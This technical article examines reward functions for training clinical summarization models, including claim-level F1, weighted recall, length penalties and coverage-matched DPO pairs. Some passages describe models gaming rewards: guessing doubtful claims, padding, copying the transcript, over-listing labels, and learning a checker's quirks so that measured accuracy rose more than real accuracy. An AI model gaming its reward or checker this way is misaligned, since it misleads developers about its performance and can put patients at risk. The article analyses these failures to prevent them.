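With β at 1, this is F1. Higher values give recall more weight, and lower values give precision more.

Suppose that a summary has N claims, S of them supported, and that the list has M facts. If each supported claim matches exactly one listed fact, precision is S/N, recall is S/M, and the formula simplifies to

Fβ = (1 + β²)S ÷ (N + β²M)

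A new claim with probability p of being supported adds (1 + β²)p to the expected numerator and 1 to the denominator. The fraction rises if (1 + β²)p is greater than the current score, so the claim is worth adding when

p > Fβ ÷ (1 + β²)

Under F1, the threshold is half the current score, so it is never above 0.5. Under precision alone, the threshold is the current precision, which is often above 0.9. The table shows the rule applied to the three summaries of the kidney stone patient, whose list has ten facts.

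| Summary | Precision | Recall | F1 | Add a claim if p exceeds | F-beta with β = 2 | Add a claim if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.875 | 0.7 | 0.778 | 0.39 | 0.729 | 0.15 |
| B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.571 | 0.29 | 0.455 | 0.09 |
| C | 1 | 0.8 | 0.889 | 0.44 | 0.833 | 0.17 |

Summary B, the short one, now ranks last. Adding the nodule, which has a 95% chance of support, raises its expected F1 from 0.571 to 0.66, whereas the same addition lowered its expected precision. Because the threshold never exceeds 0.5, a correct fact is worth including in any summary even if the checker has only an 80% chance of accepting it. Leaving out claims that the checker nearly always rejects, such as medical inferences under a very strict checker, can still raise the expected reward.

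F1 also gives a low score to accurate summaries that cover very little. *A Hybrid Hierarchical 1D-CNN-BiLSTM Framework for Extractive Summarization* (2026) describes a system that copies sentences from a report. On 353 chest X-ray reports, its summaries were fully supported by the reports but covered only 20.5% of the findings, according to rough automated measures. With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.205, F1 would be about 0.34.

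But Summary C has the highest F1, and it omits the nodule. If GRPO samples the three summaries as one group, their advantages are about +0.2 for A, −1.3 for B and +1.1 for C. Training would make B less likely, as intended, and C much more likely. C conveys eight facts and A conveys seven, but A gets no extra credit for including the only critical one. If C included the nodule instead of the time her pain began, its score would still be 0.889, unless the developer gave the nodule extra weight.

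The low threshold can make guessing worthwhile. A summary with an F1 of 0.73 gains from any claim with more than about a 37% chance of support, so the reward can favor a statement that is more likely to be wrong than right. With β at 2, the threshold for a summary with the same score falls to about 15%. Raising β to protect critical findings therefore also increases the incentive to guess. This is less of a problem for facts the model can read directly in the record, most of which have a high chance of support.

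### Training on claim F1

Jhaveri and colleagues at Oracle Health used their F1 reward to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write visit notes. GPT-4o extracted the fact list for each conversation once, before training. During training, GPT-4o split each of the model's three candidate notes into claims, and each note's reward was its F1 multiplied by 10.

In one version, any note with an F1 below 0.6 receives a reward of 0. If the three candidates were Summaries A, B and C, the ordinary rewards would be 7.8, 5.7 and 8.9, and B would fall 1.7 points below the group's average. With the cutoff, B would receive 0 and fall 5.6 points below the average, so training would discourage short notes much more strongly. But if all three notes score below 0.6, they all receive 0 and the model learns nothing from that conversation. This would tend to happen with the hardest conversations, where omissions may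 be most common.

The researchers trained the model on 800 conversations. They tested it on 200 others from the same collection and on ACI-Bench, a separate public set of visits.

| Test set | Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection | None | 0.844 | 0.646 | 0.732 |
| Same collection | F1 reward | 0.899 | 0.692 | 0.782 |
| Same collection | F1 reward with cutoff | 0.899 | 0.689 | 0.780 |
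| ACI-Bench | None | 0.886 | 0.652 | 0.753 |
| ACI-Bench | F1 reward | 0.908 | 0.697 | 0.788 |
| ACI-Bench | F1 reward with cutoff | 0.896 | 0.696 | 0.782 |

Precision and recall both improved, so the model did not gain accuracy by saying less. With the cutoff, the model reached about the same final scores after two passes through the training data instead of three.

About three in ten listed facts were still missing after training. On the first test set, the share of unsupported claims fell by about a third, from 15.6% to 10.1%, while the share of missing facts fell by about an eighth, from 35.4% to 30.8%. This is surprising because recall started lower than precision, so a one-point gain in recall would have raised F1 about 1.7 times as much as a one-point gain in precision. Missing facts may be harder to correct than unsupported claims, or the lists may include details that do not belong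 in a note. Recall counts all facts equally, so it does not measure how many of the missing ones could affect a patient.

The main test also used the same measure as the training reward. A model can learn what GPT-4o counts as a match without writing notes that are more useful to doctors. The prompt described the scoring and included an instruction to maximize F1 against a list of required facts. Jhaveri and colleagues also used GPT-5 to compare notes from before and after training. It rated the trained model's notes better more often for completeness and brevity, with little difference in factual accuracy. It also found fewer omissions in them, especially in the treatment plan and the patient's account of the problem. This makes it less likely that the gains were specific to GPT-4o's judgments, but both tests relied on language models rather than clinicians.

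Kalavantavanich, Ponarchar and colleagues (2026) got a much larger gain in recall in *ASCRIBE*, which used a similar reward to train Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model, on 300 Thai outpatient visits. On 50 test visits, recall rose from 38.4% to 61.4%, while precision fell from 84.7% to 83.5%. Results were similar on 44 visits from a separate collection. Before this training, Gemma conveyed far fewer of the listed facts than Llama did in the Oracle study, so it had more room to improve.

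They also measured recall for the facts most likely to affect care, such as symptoms, treatments and drug allergies. It rose from 46.6% to 70.3%, so about three in ten of these facts were still missing. The much larger GPT-5.4, given an ordinary prompt, included 64.0% of them. Low recall is evidently not limited to small models, at least as measured by this kind of list.

Omissions became more common when Kalavantavanich and colleagues instead rewarded the model for sharing wording with a reference note. Precision rose to 86.8%, but recall fell from 38.4% to 33.9%. They acknowledge that they tested their models partly on the measures used for training. They also validated their judges against only one physician.

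### Completeness rewards in radiology

Radiology researchers rewarded completeness several years before GRPO existed. Zhang, Merck and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary*, trained a model to write the impression of a chest X-ray report from its findings. A rule-based program recorded whether each impression reported conditions such as pneumonia or fluid around the lungs. Part of the reward was the share of conditions on which the model's impression agreed with the radiologist's, so missing a condition lowered the reward as much as inventing one.

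This reward made the summaries less generic. At one of the two hospitals, the original model wrote "no significant interval change" in 34% of its impressions, compared with 17% for radiologists. In one case, it wrote this about a patient whose lungs were filling with more fluid. Training reduced the model's rate to 24%, and the new impression for that patient reported the fluid. Two radiologists compared impressions for 50 reports from the same hospital. They ranked the trained model's version higher for correctness and completeness in 31% of comparisons and lower in 14%.

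*Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation* (Miura, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that writes reports directly from X-rays. Its first reward was an F1 score for the medical terms that the generated report shared with the radiologist's. This encouraged the model to report too much disease. Such a reward can mislead partly because "there is a pleural effusion" and "there is no pleural effusion" contain the same medical terms. The second reward therefore gave no credit for a term if its sentence contradicted the radiologist's report.

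Another way to tell these sentences apart is to use RadGraph, which labels each observation as present, absent or uncertain. Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues (2022) tested three F1 rewards based on RadGraph in *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards*. The best one checked each term, its label and whether the term was related to any other. It raised an F1 score for five common conditions from 44.8 to 62.2. The strictest one also required the type of relation and the related term to match, and reached only 51.4.

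Gundersen and colleagues later trained on a similarly strict version, and their model's reports shrank to less than half their original length. The weaker result from 2022 supports the idea that exact matching gives too little credit to correct findings worded differently. That problem cannot fully explain the later drop in length, because the earlier model's reports stayed close in wording to the radiologists'.

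Newer systems use GRPO to reward reports for identifying the correct conditions. In *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used F1 across 14 conditions as the reward and reached an F1 of 0.516. They needed only a fifth of the available examples for this stage of training, and favored images for which the model's repeated reports disagreed about the diagnosis.

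### Adjusting the balance after training

F1 fixes the balance between precision and recall during training, but different uses need different balances. A screening program may accept false alarms in order to miss fewer cases, while a doctor confirming a diagnosis may want only reliable findings. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation*, built a chest X-ray model with an adjustable setting, λ, that runs from 0 to 1. The clinical part of the reward is

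λ × precision + (1 − λ) × recall

During training, the program picks a random λ for each example and gives it to the model along with the image. The model learns to write differently for different values of λ, so a user can later choose a value without retraining the model.

This weighted average has its own inclusion rule. With the same assumptions as before, a new claim changes expected precision by (p − S/N)/(N + 1) and expected recall by p/M. It is therefore worth adding when

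p > λM(S/N) ÷ [λM + (1 − λ)(N + 1)]

When λ is 1, only precision counts, and the threshold for Summary B is 1. The threshold drops to 0.95 when λ is 0.9, 0.67 when it is 0.5, and 0.46 when it is 0.3. When λ is 0, any claim with a chance of being right is worth adding. Even a small weight on recall can make a nearly certain finding worth including, but more doubtful findings need a larger weight.

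In tests by Chen, Jin and colleagues, raising λ increased precision and lowered recall, as intended. At λ = 0.3, where F1 was highest, the model found about two-thirds of the conditions in the radiologists' reports (recall 0.656), but about half of the conditions it reported did not match those reports (precision 0.505). A summarizer working from text should do better because it does not have to interpret an image.

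Including recall in the reward was not enough to improve recall. When the researchers trained without comparing several reports for the same image, the clinical reward raised precision from 0.392 to 0.590 but barely changed recall, which went from 0.335 to 0.330. Recall reached 0.656 only when they combined the clinical reward with that comparison. A developer who adds a recall term should therefore measure recall separately, because a better overall score can come entirely from precision.

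Clinicians may find it difficult to choose a value for λ. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) infer the balance from a user's choices between pairs of outputs. They trained 29 versions of a small model for radiology summaries, each on a different quality measure. From about 100 choices, their method estimates how much the user values each measure, then uses those estimates as weights to average the models' parameters. Language models playing six readers with different preferences provided the choices. These simulated readers preferred the personalized model to an equal mix in 91.7% of comparisons with a clear winner.

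The same simulated readers supplied the choices and judged the results, so the experiment mainly shows that the method can follow a preference. The method might not prevent omissions. A doctor comparing two well-written summaries may not notice that both lack the nodule, and so could not express a preference for including it.

### What goes on the fact list

The effect of a recall term depends on who or what compiles the list of facts. In the Oracle project, the list contained everything GPT-4o extracted from the conversation. This helps safety because an incidental finding gets onto the list even if no doctor mentioned it in a note, but minor details get onto it too, so each fact affects the score less. If the kidney stone patient's list had 40 facts instead of 10, adding the nodule to Summary B would raise its F1 by about 0.04 instead of 0.10.

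The lists of facts used to measure recall can be broad. In the Thai project, Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the facts and sorted them into six levels of importance. The lowest level covers vague complaints, administrative details and other irrelevant statements, so a note with perfect recall on the full list would be a poor one. Recall scores of 60% or 70% are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much of the list an experienced doctor would include.

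A list drawn from a human-written note, like the one Xie and colleagues use, solves the problem of minor details because the doctor has already decided what to include, but it also builds the doctor's omissions into the reward. Suppose the kidney stone patient's doctor recorded nine of the ten facts and forgot the nodule. Summary A's mention of the nodule would count as an unsupported claim. A's F1 would fall from 0.778 to 0.706, while C's would rise from 0.889 to 0.941. Training on this reward would push the model to leave out the nodule.

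A third option is to have a model select the important facts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, did this for general questions that a model answers from memory. They sampled eight answers to each question from the original model, extracted the claims and checked them against Wikipedia. They then made a checklist of the supported claims, leaving out duplicates and unimportant ones. This took about 20 hours, but they could reuse the checklists in later training runs.

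During training, a program labels each item on the checklist as consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. The recall reward is the share of all items that are consistent, and the precision reward is the same share with missing items excluded. A third reward, for truthfulness, covers claims that are not on the checklist. A small model trained on verified and refuted claims estimates how likely each claim in the answer is to be true, and the truthfulness reward is the average of these estimates.

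The table shows how different weights affected Qwen2.5-14B on LongWiki, one of the test sets. Recall here measures the number of supported claims against a target of 32, regardless of what the claims are about.

| Weights for recall, precision and truthfulness | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.435 | 0.661 |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.424 | 0.678 |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.552 | 0.681 |
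| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0.679 | 0.434 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.724 | 0.369 |

This is some of the clearest evidence that rewarding only accuracy can make a model say less. With the truthfulness reward alone, precision rose by 29 points but recall fell by nearly half. Giving the checklist half the weight kept recall slightly above its original level and still improved precision by 12 points. However, on another test set, LongFact, the truthfulness reward alone raised recall slightly, from 0.614 to 0.633, but a judge preferred the resulting answers to the original model's only 36.8% of the time, compared with 94.6% for the balanced reward.

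A developer could build a similar checklist for a clinical summary by pooling the supported facts from several drafts. Kernberg and colleagues found that repeated notes from the same transcript often omitted different facts, so pooling would recover many of them. But if every draft left out the nodule, the checklist would too. Extracting facts from the record and filtering them for importance seems safer, as long as the filter does not discard incidental findings.

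### Longer notes, padding and length penalties

If an F1 reward checks precision against the transcript and also takes its fact list from the transcript, a copy of the transcript would have perfect precision and recall. It would earn the highest possible reward but save the doctor no reading time. Measuring precision against a human-written note avoids this, because most of a copied transcript would not match the note.

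Jhaveri and colleagues describe precision in two ways, so it is unclear how much the Oracle reward allows such copying. Their formula checks claims against the conversation, while their training procedure compares them with the stored list. The second method would discourage the model from including small talk, since a true statement missing from the list would lower precision. But it would also penalize the model for reporting an important fact that GPT-4o failed to extract.

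Under the first method, padding can still raise the score. Adding ten obvious statements that cover no new listed facts would increase Summary A's F1 from 0.778 to 0.80. The effect is smaller than under precision alone, because recall stays at 0.7 and limits the combined score.

The Oracle results show little sign of padding, since GPT-5 preferred the trained model's notes for brevity. In the Thai study, the notes became less similar to those physicians wrote, with scores for shared wording falling from 0.318 to 0.229 on the first test set. Longer notes would lower these scores, but so would different phrasing.

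Including more detail may also make a model more vulnerable to errors in its source. On the separate set of 44 visits, the Thai models trained for completeness and support had a precision of about 87% to 88% with human transcripts and 65.1% to 69.9% with automatic speech recognition. Kalavantavanich and colleagues found that models trained with GRPO generally lost more than the large commercial models did. This may be because a model trained to report more of the conversation also reports more of the transcription errors.

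Outside medicine, rewards for coverage have clearly led to longer output. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a model that names the emotions a person expresses. Its score ignored synonyms, so extra words did not lower the score and gave the model more chances to match the right answer. The model began listing many emotions, so the researchers added a penalty for naming too many.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, had the same problem with summaries of news and scientific articles. Their reward compares the topics of the summary with those of each source document and combines coverage and precision in the same way as F1. In early trials, some summaries were up to five times the target length. They therefore added a second reward based on length:

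e^(−|target length − actual length| ÷ target length)

A summary of exactly the right length scores 1, one twice as long scores 0.37, and one five times as long scores 0.02. A summary half the target length scores 0.61, so the formula penalizes short summaries less than long ones. For clinical use, a developer might prefer the opposite, or set a different target for each patient, because a three-week hospital stay with several complications needs a longer summary than a two-night stay for a kidney stone.

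How a developer applies the penalty also matters. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) compares adding a length term to the main reward with multiplying the two. Adding the term made the model worse at its task at every penalty strength, while multiplying allowed steady improvement. This is probably because an added length term rewards brevity even when the text is poor. With multiplication, a short text earns little unless it also does well on the main task.

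Any effective length penalty forces the model to choose what to leave out, which brings back part of the original problem. Suppose a developer subtracts 0.07 from the kidney stone patient's F1 for every claim. The first seven correct facts each raise F1 by more than 0.07, but the eighth raises it by only 0.065. The highest-scoring summary therefore has seven facts, and its score is the same whether or not the nodule is one of them.

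## Preference pairs matched for coverage

With DPO, a developer can guard against omissions by pairing summaries that contain about the same amount of information. The model learns from the differences between the two summaries in each pair, so these pairs are unlikely to teach it to write less. Liu and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to summaries of hospital courses in a method called VERI-DPO. Their trained model made fewer unsupported claims without writing shorter summaries, but they measured coverage by counting claims, regardless of importance.

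### How pairs teach a model to say less

Suppose a checker compares the kidney stone patient's Summaries A and B, and a developer marks B as preferred because all its claims are supported. B lacks A's false statement about vomiting, but it also has half as many claims and doesn't mention the nodule. DPO makes B as a whole more likely relative to A, and the pair doesn't record which of these differences made B better.

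One such pair does little harm, but thousands of them can change how a model writes. As Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, explain, DPO can learn any feature that differs on average between preferred and rejected outputs, even if it has nothing to do with quality. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, note that this begins with the first training step. At that point the model is identical to its starting version, so every pair has the same weight. In a simple model that scores each feature separately, the first step changes the weight on a feature in proportion to

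average value in preferred outputs − average value in rejected outputs

If the preferred summaries have two fewer claims on average, the first step favors shorter summaries for every patient, whether or not the missing claims were false. Adding more such pairs doesn't help, because the average difference stays the same. Moya and colleagues point out that even when the averages are equal, a model can come to rely on a feature such as length if differences in length tend to accompany differences in quality. Keeping the two outputs in every pair close in length limits both problems.

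Chen and colleagues found that pairs chosen for accuracy tend to favor short text. Seethakantha and colleagues did not match their drafts and revisions for coverage, which could have guarded against this. General preference data often has the opposite bias. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open language model, describes preferred answers that were much longer than the rejected ones, which led models to write more. The model's developers limited the length difference to 100 tokens in their chat data.

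Matching need not discard much data. Chen and colleagues sampled ten answers per question, and for about 3,700 of 4,000 questions they found a pair that met their 10% limit on length and differed in precision by more than ten percentage points.

Two texts of similar length can differ in detail. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) used DPO to train four models to summarize news articles and Reddit posts in one sentence. It paired summaries with similar wording and kept a pair only if two automatic measures of how well the source supported a summary agreed on which was better. Training raised a separate support score for every model on both kinds of text. But when GPT-4o-mini compared the summaries for overall quality, it chose those from before training more often in seven of eight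 tests. The summaries it chose had more detail, while the trained models wrote more abstractly and dropped some details that they might have got wrong.

Ye and colleagues consider some of those details unnecessary. Still, the main difference between two nearly identical sentences may be that one omits a doubtful detail. Training on such a pair could teach omission even more directly than training on two very different summaries.

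### How VERI-DPO builds its pairs

Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on intensive care records from MIMIC-III. Each prompt contains excerpts from one patient's notes in time order, and the model writes eight candidate summaries. A program splits each candidate into claims about one sentence long. A small language model trained as a checker then retrieves evidence from the patient's record and labels each claim Supported, Not Supported or Not Addressed, as in VeriFact.

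Each candidate then gets a utility score:

utility = supported claims − penalties + 0.25 × all scored claims

One Not Supported claim and one Not Addressed claim together subtract 3.5 points. The coverage term, the last in the formula, adds a quarter of a point for every claim, regardless of its label. The table compares two hypothetical candidates.

| | Longer summary | Shorter summary |
|---|---|---|
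| Supported claims | 10 | 4 |
| Not Supported claims | 1 | 0 |
| Not Addressed claims | 1 | 0 |
| Utility | 10 − 3.5 + 3 = 9.5 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Score per claim, without the coverage term | 6.5/12 = 0.54 | 4/4 = 1 |

The longer summary has the higher utility mainly because the formula adds up points instead of averaging them. The shorter one would score higher per claim. The coverage term does not decide this comparison, because without it the totals would be 6.5 and 4.

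Adding points also makes it more worthwhile to include doubtful claims. If a claim that fails is equally likely to get either of the two negative labels, including a claim raises expected utility when its chance of being supported is above about 55%. The usual threshold under a precision score is much higher.

A summary becomes the preferred one in a training pair only if it has a higher utility and fewer Not Supported claims than the rejected summary. The rejected summary must contain at least one claim that the checker labels Not Supported with high confidence. The two must also be similar in length and differ by no more than six scored claims. The summaries in the table differ by eight, so the method would discard that pair regardless of their utilities.

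Summaries A and B differ by only four claims, but they would not form a pair either. B could not be the preferred summary because its utility is 5 and A's is at least 5.5, and it could not be the rejected summary because it has no errors. The method therefore avoids teaching the model to prefer B.

A limit of six claims is loose when a typical summary has about 18, but the preferred summaries averaged only 0.3 more claims and 23 more characters than the rejected ones. They averaged 0.4 Not Supported claims, compared with 4.3 in the rejected summaries.

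Liu and colleagues also checked for short summaries when choosing which version of the trained model to keep. At least 80% of a version's summaries had to pass basic checks for length, format and repetition. Their average length had to be at least 95% of the original model's, and the average number of scored claims could fall by no more than 0.5. The last two limits apply to averages, so a model could pass while omitting a critical finding from some patients' summaries.

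### Results on new patients

Liu and colleagues tested the model on 120 prompts from patients who were not in the training data. They also tried two simpler uses of the checker. In one, they trained the model to imitate the preferred summaries without showing it the rejected ones. In the other, they left the model unchanged and picked the best of eight drafts for each prompt. GPT-4o, which played no part in the training, also scored the summaries.

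| Version | Not Supported, own checker | Supported claims, own checker | Not Supported, GPT-4o | Supported claims, GPT-4o | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.7% | 15.0 | 11.6% | 12.0 | 1,855 |
| Imitating preferred summaries | 10.1% | 14.4 | 10.0% | 12.8 | 1,865 |
| Best of eight drafts | 3.4% | 18.9 | 8.3% | 14.4 | 1,900 |
| VERI-DPO | 1.9% | 19.1 | 6.4% | 14.6 | 2,159 |

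VERI-DPO lowered the rate of Not Supported claims by 82% according to its own checker, but by only 45% according to GPT-4o. The model probably learned some of the checker's quirks as well as how to write more accurately. The checker was also unreliable. Of two versions tested on new patients, one found 41% of the Not Supported claims and the other 28%, and fewer than a quarter of the claims that either version flagged were truly Not Supported. Liu and colleagues set it to flag fewer claims when building pairs, to reduce false alarms. GPT-4o's figures are therefore the better estimate of the improvement.

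Supported claims increased under both judges, so the model did not become more accurate by saying less. It mostly replaced weak claims with supported ones. On a smaller set of prompts used to choose among trained versions, supported claims rose from 14.2 to 18.3 per summary and the other two kinds fell from 3.3 to 0.5 combined, while the total rose only from 17.5 to 18.9.

Summaries also became longer as training continued. With one setting, they averaged 1,912 characters after one pass through the pairs and 2,105 after three. The preferred summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones, which may have contributed to this, as Moya and colleagues' account would suggest.

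These averages appear to cover only the summaries that passed the basic checks. About 23% of the original model's summaries and 18% of the trained model's failed. A summary could fail for being too short or having too few claims, so the averages may exclude some of the worst omissions. This exclusion probably doesn't explain the improvement, because the trained model had fewer failures.

Two researchers in the field then made 100 blinded comparisons between the original and trained models. They judged VERI-DPO more faithful in 56 and the original model more faithful in 18. Liu and colleagues also tested the trained model, without further training, on 1,000 patients from MIMIC-IV, a later database from the same hospital. The rate of Not Supported claims fell again, and the number of scored claims hardly changed. The result is therefore less likely to have depended on the first dataset, which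 covered only 100 patients, but this test does not show how the model would perform on another hospital's notes.

### Training without the coverage controls

The most useful experiment for studying omissions removed the coverage controls. Without them, the preferred summary in a pair had on average about 1.6 fewer claims than the rejected one. The preferred summaries also had slightly fewer Not Supported claims than those in the matched pairs, about 0.3 per summary instead of 0.4, so a developer who checked only for errors would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

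The model trained on these pairs wrote summaries with 12.36 supported claims on average, compared with 13.11 for the model trained with the controls. It also repeated itself more. The theory predicts this result, which comes from clinical summaries, whereas much of the other evidence comes from news articles or general questions.

The effect is modest, at about 6% of supported claims. The experiment also removed several controls at once, so its results don't show whether the limit on claims, the limit on length or another control made the difference. Even so, matching pairs takes little extra work once a developer has sampled and checked several candidates, and a loss of this size seems worth preventing.

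It is less clear that the controls protect the information a doctor most needs. The blinded comparisons covered information preservation as well as faithfulness, but nobody checked whether particular critical findings survived. A matched pair could still do harm. Summaries A and C both have eight claims, and C has the higher utility because all of its claims are supported. If the checker confidently labeled A's statement about vomiting Not Supported, and the two summaries were similar in length, the method could train the model to prefer C even though it omits the nodule.

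Counting claims of about a sentence each can also miss omissions within a sentence. A sentence that reports the nodule and the need for a repeat scan could count as one claim, and could still count as one if the model dropped the repeat scan, which the family doctor has to act on. Splitting sentences into smaller facts would lower the count when the repeat scan was dropped, but the model could restore it by adding any other supported fact. Only a score that weights facts by importance would distinguish the repeat scan from the fact that replaced it.

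### Pairs that differ in one finding

Another way to cancel an unwanted difference between preferred and rejected outputs is to add ties, as Moya and colleagues do. Ties are pairs of equally good outputs that differ only in an irrelevant feature such as wordiness. They randomly label one output in each pair as preferred. If the model already favors shorter outputs, training on ties moves it back toward having no preference about length.

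Yamamoto and Kawahara reversed some of the existing pairs instead. They were teaching a model new facts, and about two-thirds of its rejected answers were factually correct and differed from the preferred ones only in style. They marked those answers as preferred and weighted the reversed pairs so that the differences in style canceled out. For example, if two pairs differ in their facts and three only in style, each reversed pair gets a weight of 2/3, and the net effect on style is 2 − 3 × 2/3 = 0.

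These methods suit features that should not affect which summary is preferred, but clinical content should affect it. Making a model indifferent to length does not by itself teach it to include the nodule. A developer could teach this with pairs of summaries that differ only in whether they mention the nodule.

In *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) built pairs like this for a model that writes reports from chest X-rays. They edited a report the model had written into two versions, one that mentioned a specific finding, such as a small amount of fluid around the left lung, and one that omitted it. If the patient had the finding, the version that mentioned it should be preferred.

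It was difficult to know which patients had the finding because the original reports also had omissions. Radiologists who reviewed a set of chest X-rays found that the reports had left out 14 of 32 enlarged hearts and 21 of 55 cases of partial lung collapse. If a developer assumed that every unmentioned finding was absent, DPO would teach the model to repeat these omissions.

Kobayashi and colleagues therefore treat an unmentioned finding as unknown. They estimate how common the finding is among all patients, then use that estimate to correct the training loss for patients whose reports omit a finding they have. The correction assumes that doctors are equally likely to mention every case of a given type. Doctors may omit subtle cases more often, so the method treats mild and severe cases as separate types. In tests with several conditions, models trained this way detected more findings than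 models trained the standard way, including some that the original reports had missed.

A summarizer that works from text would not need this correction when the record states the finding. A developer could delete the sentence about the nodule from Summary A and mark the complete version as preferred. The two versions would differ by one claim, and in this case the model should learn from that difference. Making such pairs for every fact in the record would teach the model to include everything, so someone would still have to decide which findings need a pair.

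## Checklists and weights for critical findings

Choosing which findings need a preference pair is much like choosing which facts should count most in a score. Under plain F1, the lung nodule is one fact in ten, so Summary C, which omits it, scores higher than Summary A. A developer can change this by giving the nodule more weight or by capping the score of any summary that omits it.

### Weights and score caps

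Weighted recall adds up the weights of the facts instead of counting them:

weighted recall = weight of the facts the summary conveys ÷ weight of all facts on the list

Suppose the nodule has a weight of 5 and the kidney stone patient's other nine facts have a weight of 1 each, for a total of 14. Summary A conveys the nodule and six other facts, so its weighted recall is 11/14, or 0.786. Summary C conveys eight facts but not the nodule, so its weighted recall is 8/14, or 0.571. The table combines weighted recall with precision in the same way as F1. The last column caps the score at 0.5 for any summary that omits the nodule.

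| Summary | Plain F1 | Weighted recall | Weighted F1 | Weighted F1 with a cap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.78 | 0.786 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.57 | 0.286 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.89 | 0.571 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

A now ranks first, but only because the weight is large enough. With a weight of 2 for the nodule, C would still score higher, 0.84 to 0.79. With a weight of 3, A would lead by less than 0.01.

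Training can make summaries like C more likely even when the reward ranks A first. If GRPO samples the three summaries as one group, their advantages under weighted F1 are about +1.0 for A, −1.4 for B and +0.4 for C. C's advantage is positive because B scores so much worse. With the cap, the advantages are about +1.4, −0.9 and −0.5, so training makes both summaries without the nodule less likely. This is a good reason to prefer a cap when a finding is essential.

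However, a cap may give the same score to a summary that reports two of a patient's three critical findings and one that reports none, because both reach the cap. And if every summary in a group omits the nodule, neither a weight nor a cap can train the model to include it, since GRPO only compares the summaries it has sampled. The developer would then need another way to get the nodule into a sample, such as a prompt that requests incidental findings.

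Large weights also make guessing more worthwhile. Adding the nodule to Summary B raises its expected weighted F1 if the claim has more than about a 6.5% chance of being supported, compared with 29% under plain F1. A model could raise its expected score by stating that a patient is allergic to penicillin when that is uncertain, and a falsely reported allergy can keep her from getting the best antibiotic. A developer who weights critical findings heavily should probably penalize invented ones heavily too.

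*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) recommends keeping such errors out of the total. Before anyone sees a model's answer, the people who write each test case list the unacceptable actions and omissions for that patient. An answer that commits one gets a safety flag, which assessors report separately so that a high total cannot hide it. This works well for evaluation, but GRPO needs a single number for each output, so a developer would have to turn the flag into a cap or a penalty before training on it.

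### Key facts chosen by physicians

Weights and caps depend on good judgment about which findings are critical. The most direct way to get it is to have a physician decide for each patient. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) did this for 30 patients from Stanford's general medicine service. Senior physicians read each patient's original discharge summary and chose three facts that a good summary must include, with optional suggestions from a language model. One was that the patient would return the next week to have a small skin cancer removed from the right cheek. Ten language models then judged, by majority vote, whether an AI-written summary included each fact.

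Seven physicians made the same judgments for 60 summaries. The models' majority verdict agreed with the physicians' at 0.81 for summaries written with GPT-4o and 0.75 for those written with DeepSeek-R1, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the GPT-4o summaries, a single physician agreed with the other six at 0.67 on average, so a group of models can probably replace a physician for this narrow task.

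These figures measure agreement about whether a fact is in the summary, not whether it is critical. They do not show whether another physician would have chosen the same three facts, a choice Grolleau and colleagues describe as inherently subjective.

GPT-4o, which is well behind current models, included only 48% of the key facts that physicians considered essential when given a single prompt. It included 65% with a longer procedure. The model first drafted a summary from the admission note and the last progress note, then added information from the other notes one at a time, and finally checked for unsupported claims.

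This way of choosing facts could easily miss the nodule, because the physicians chose from a colleague's discharge summary, and such summaries often leave nodules out. Only 5 of the 90 key facts were follow-up actions, and most of the rest were diagnoses or changes in treatment. Choosing from the full record would be safer but slower. Grolleau and colleagues kept the list to three facts so that busy clinicians could manage it, and they acknowledge that the method cannot detect other omissions.

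### Importance estimated by a model

A language model can estimate the importance of every fact in the source. In *MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023), importance depends on how much a fact affects the diagnosis. GPT-4 extracts the facts from a doctor-patient conversation and lists up to ten possible diagnoses. It then sorts the facts into critical, important and other. The penalty is 1 point for omitting a critical fact, 0.5 for an important one and 0.1 for any other.

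One of their patients was a 49-year-old woman with fatigue and dizziness. Her summary omitted five facts:

| Omitted fact | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Her hemoglobin was low | 1 |
| Her heart function was slightly reduced | 0.5 |
| She had no shortness of breath or trouble lying flat | 0.1 |
| She had traveled to Vermont | 0.1 |
| She had eaten two cheeseburgers on the trip | 0.1 |

The total penalty is 1.8, and more than half of it comes from omitting the low hemoglobin, which could explain both symptoms. A simple count would give that omission the same weight as the cheeseburgers.

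The method also protects facts that are the only evidence for a diagnosis, even an unlikely one. GPT-4 groups the facts that support or contradict each diagnosis by the bodily process they point to. A fact in a group of n gets a uniqueness score of 1/n, and the penalty is the larger of this score and the importance score. For example, a patient's liking for iceberg lettuce is normally trivial, but it could matter a great deal if it were the only evidence of a *Listeria* infection.

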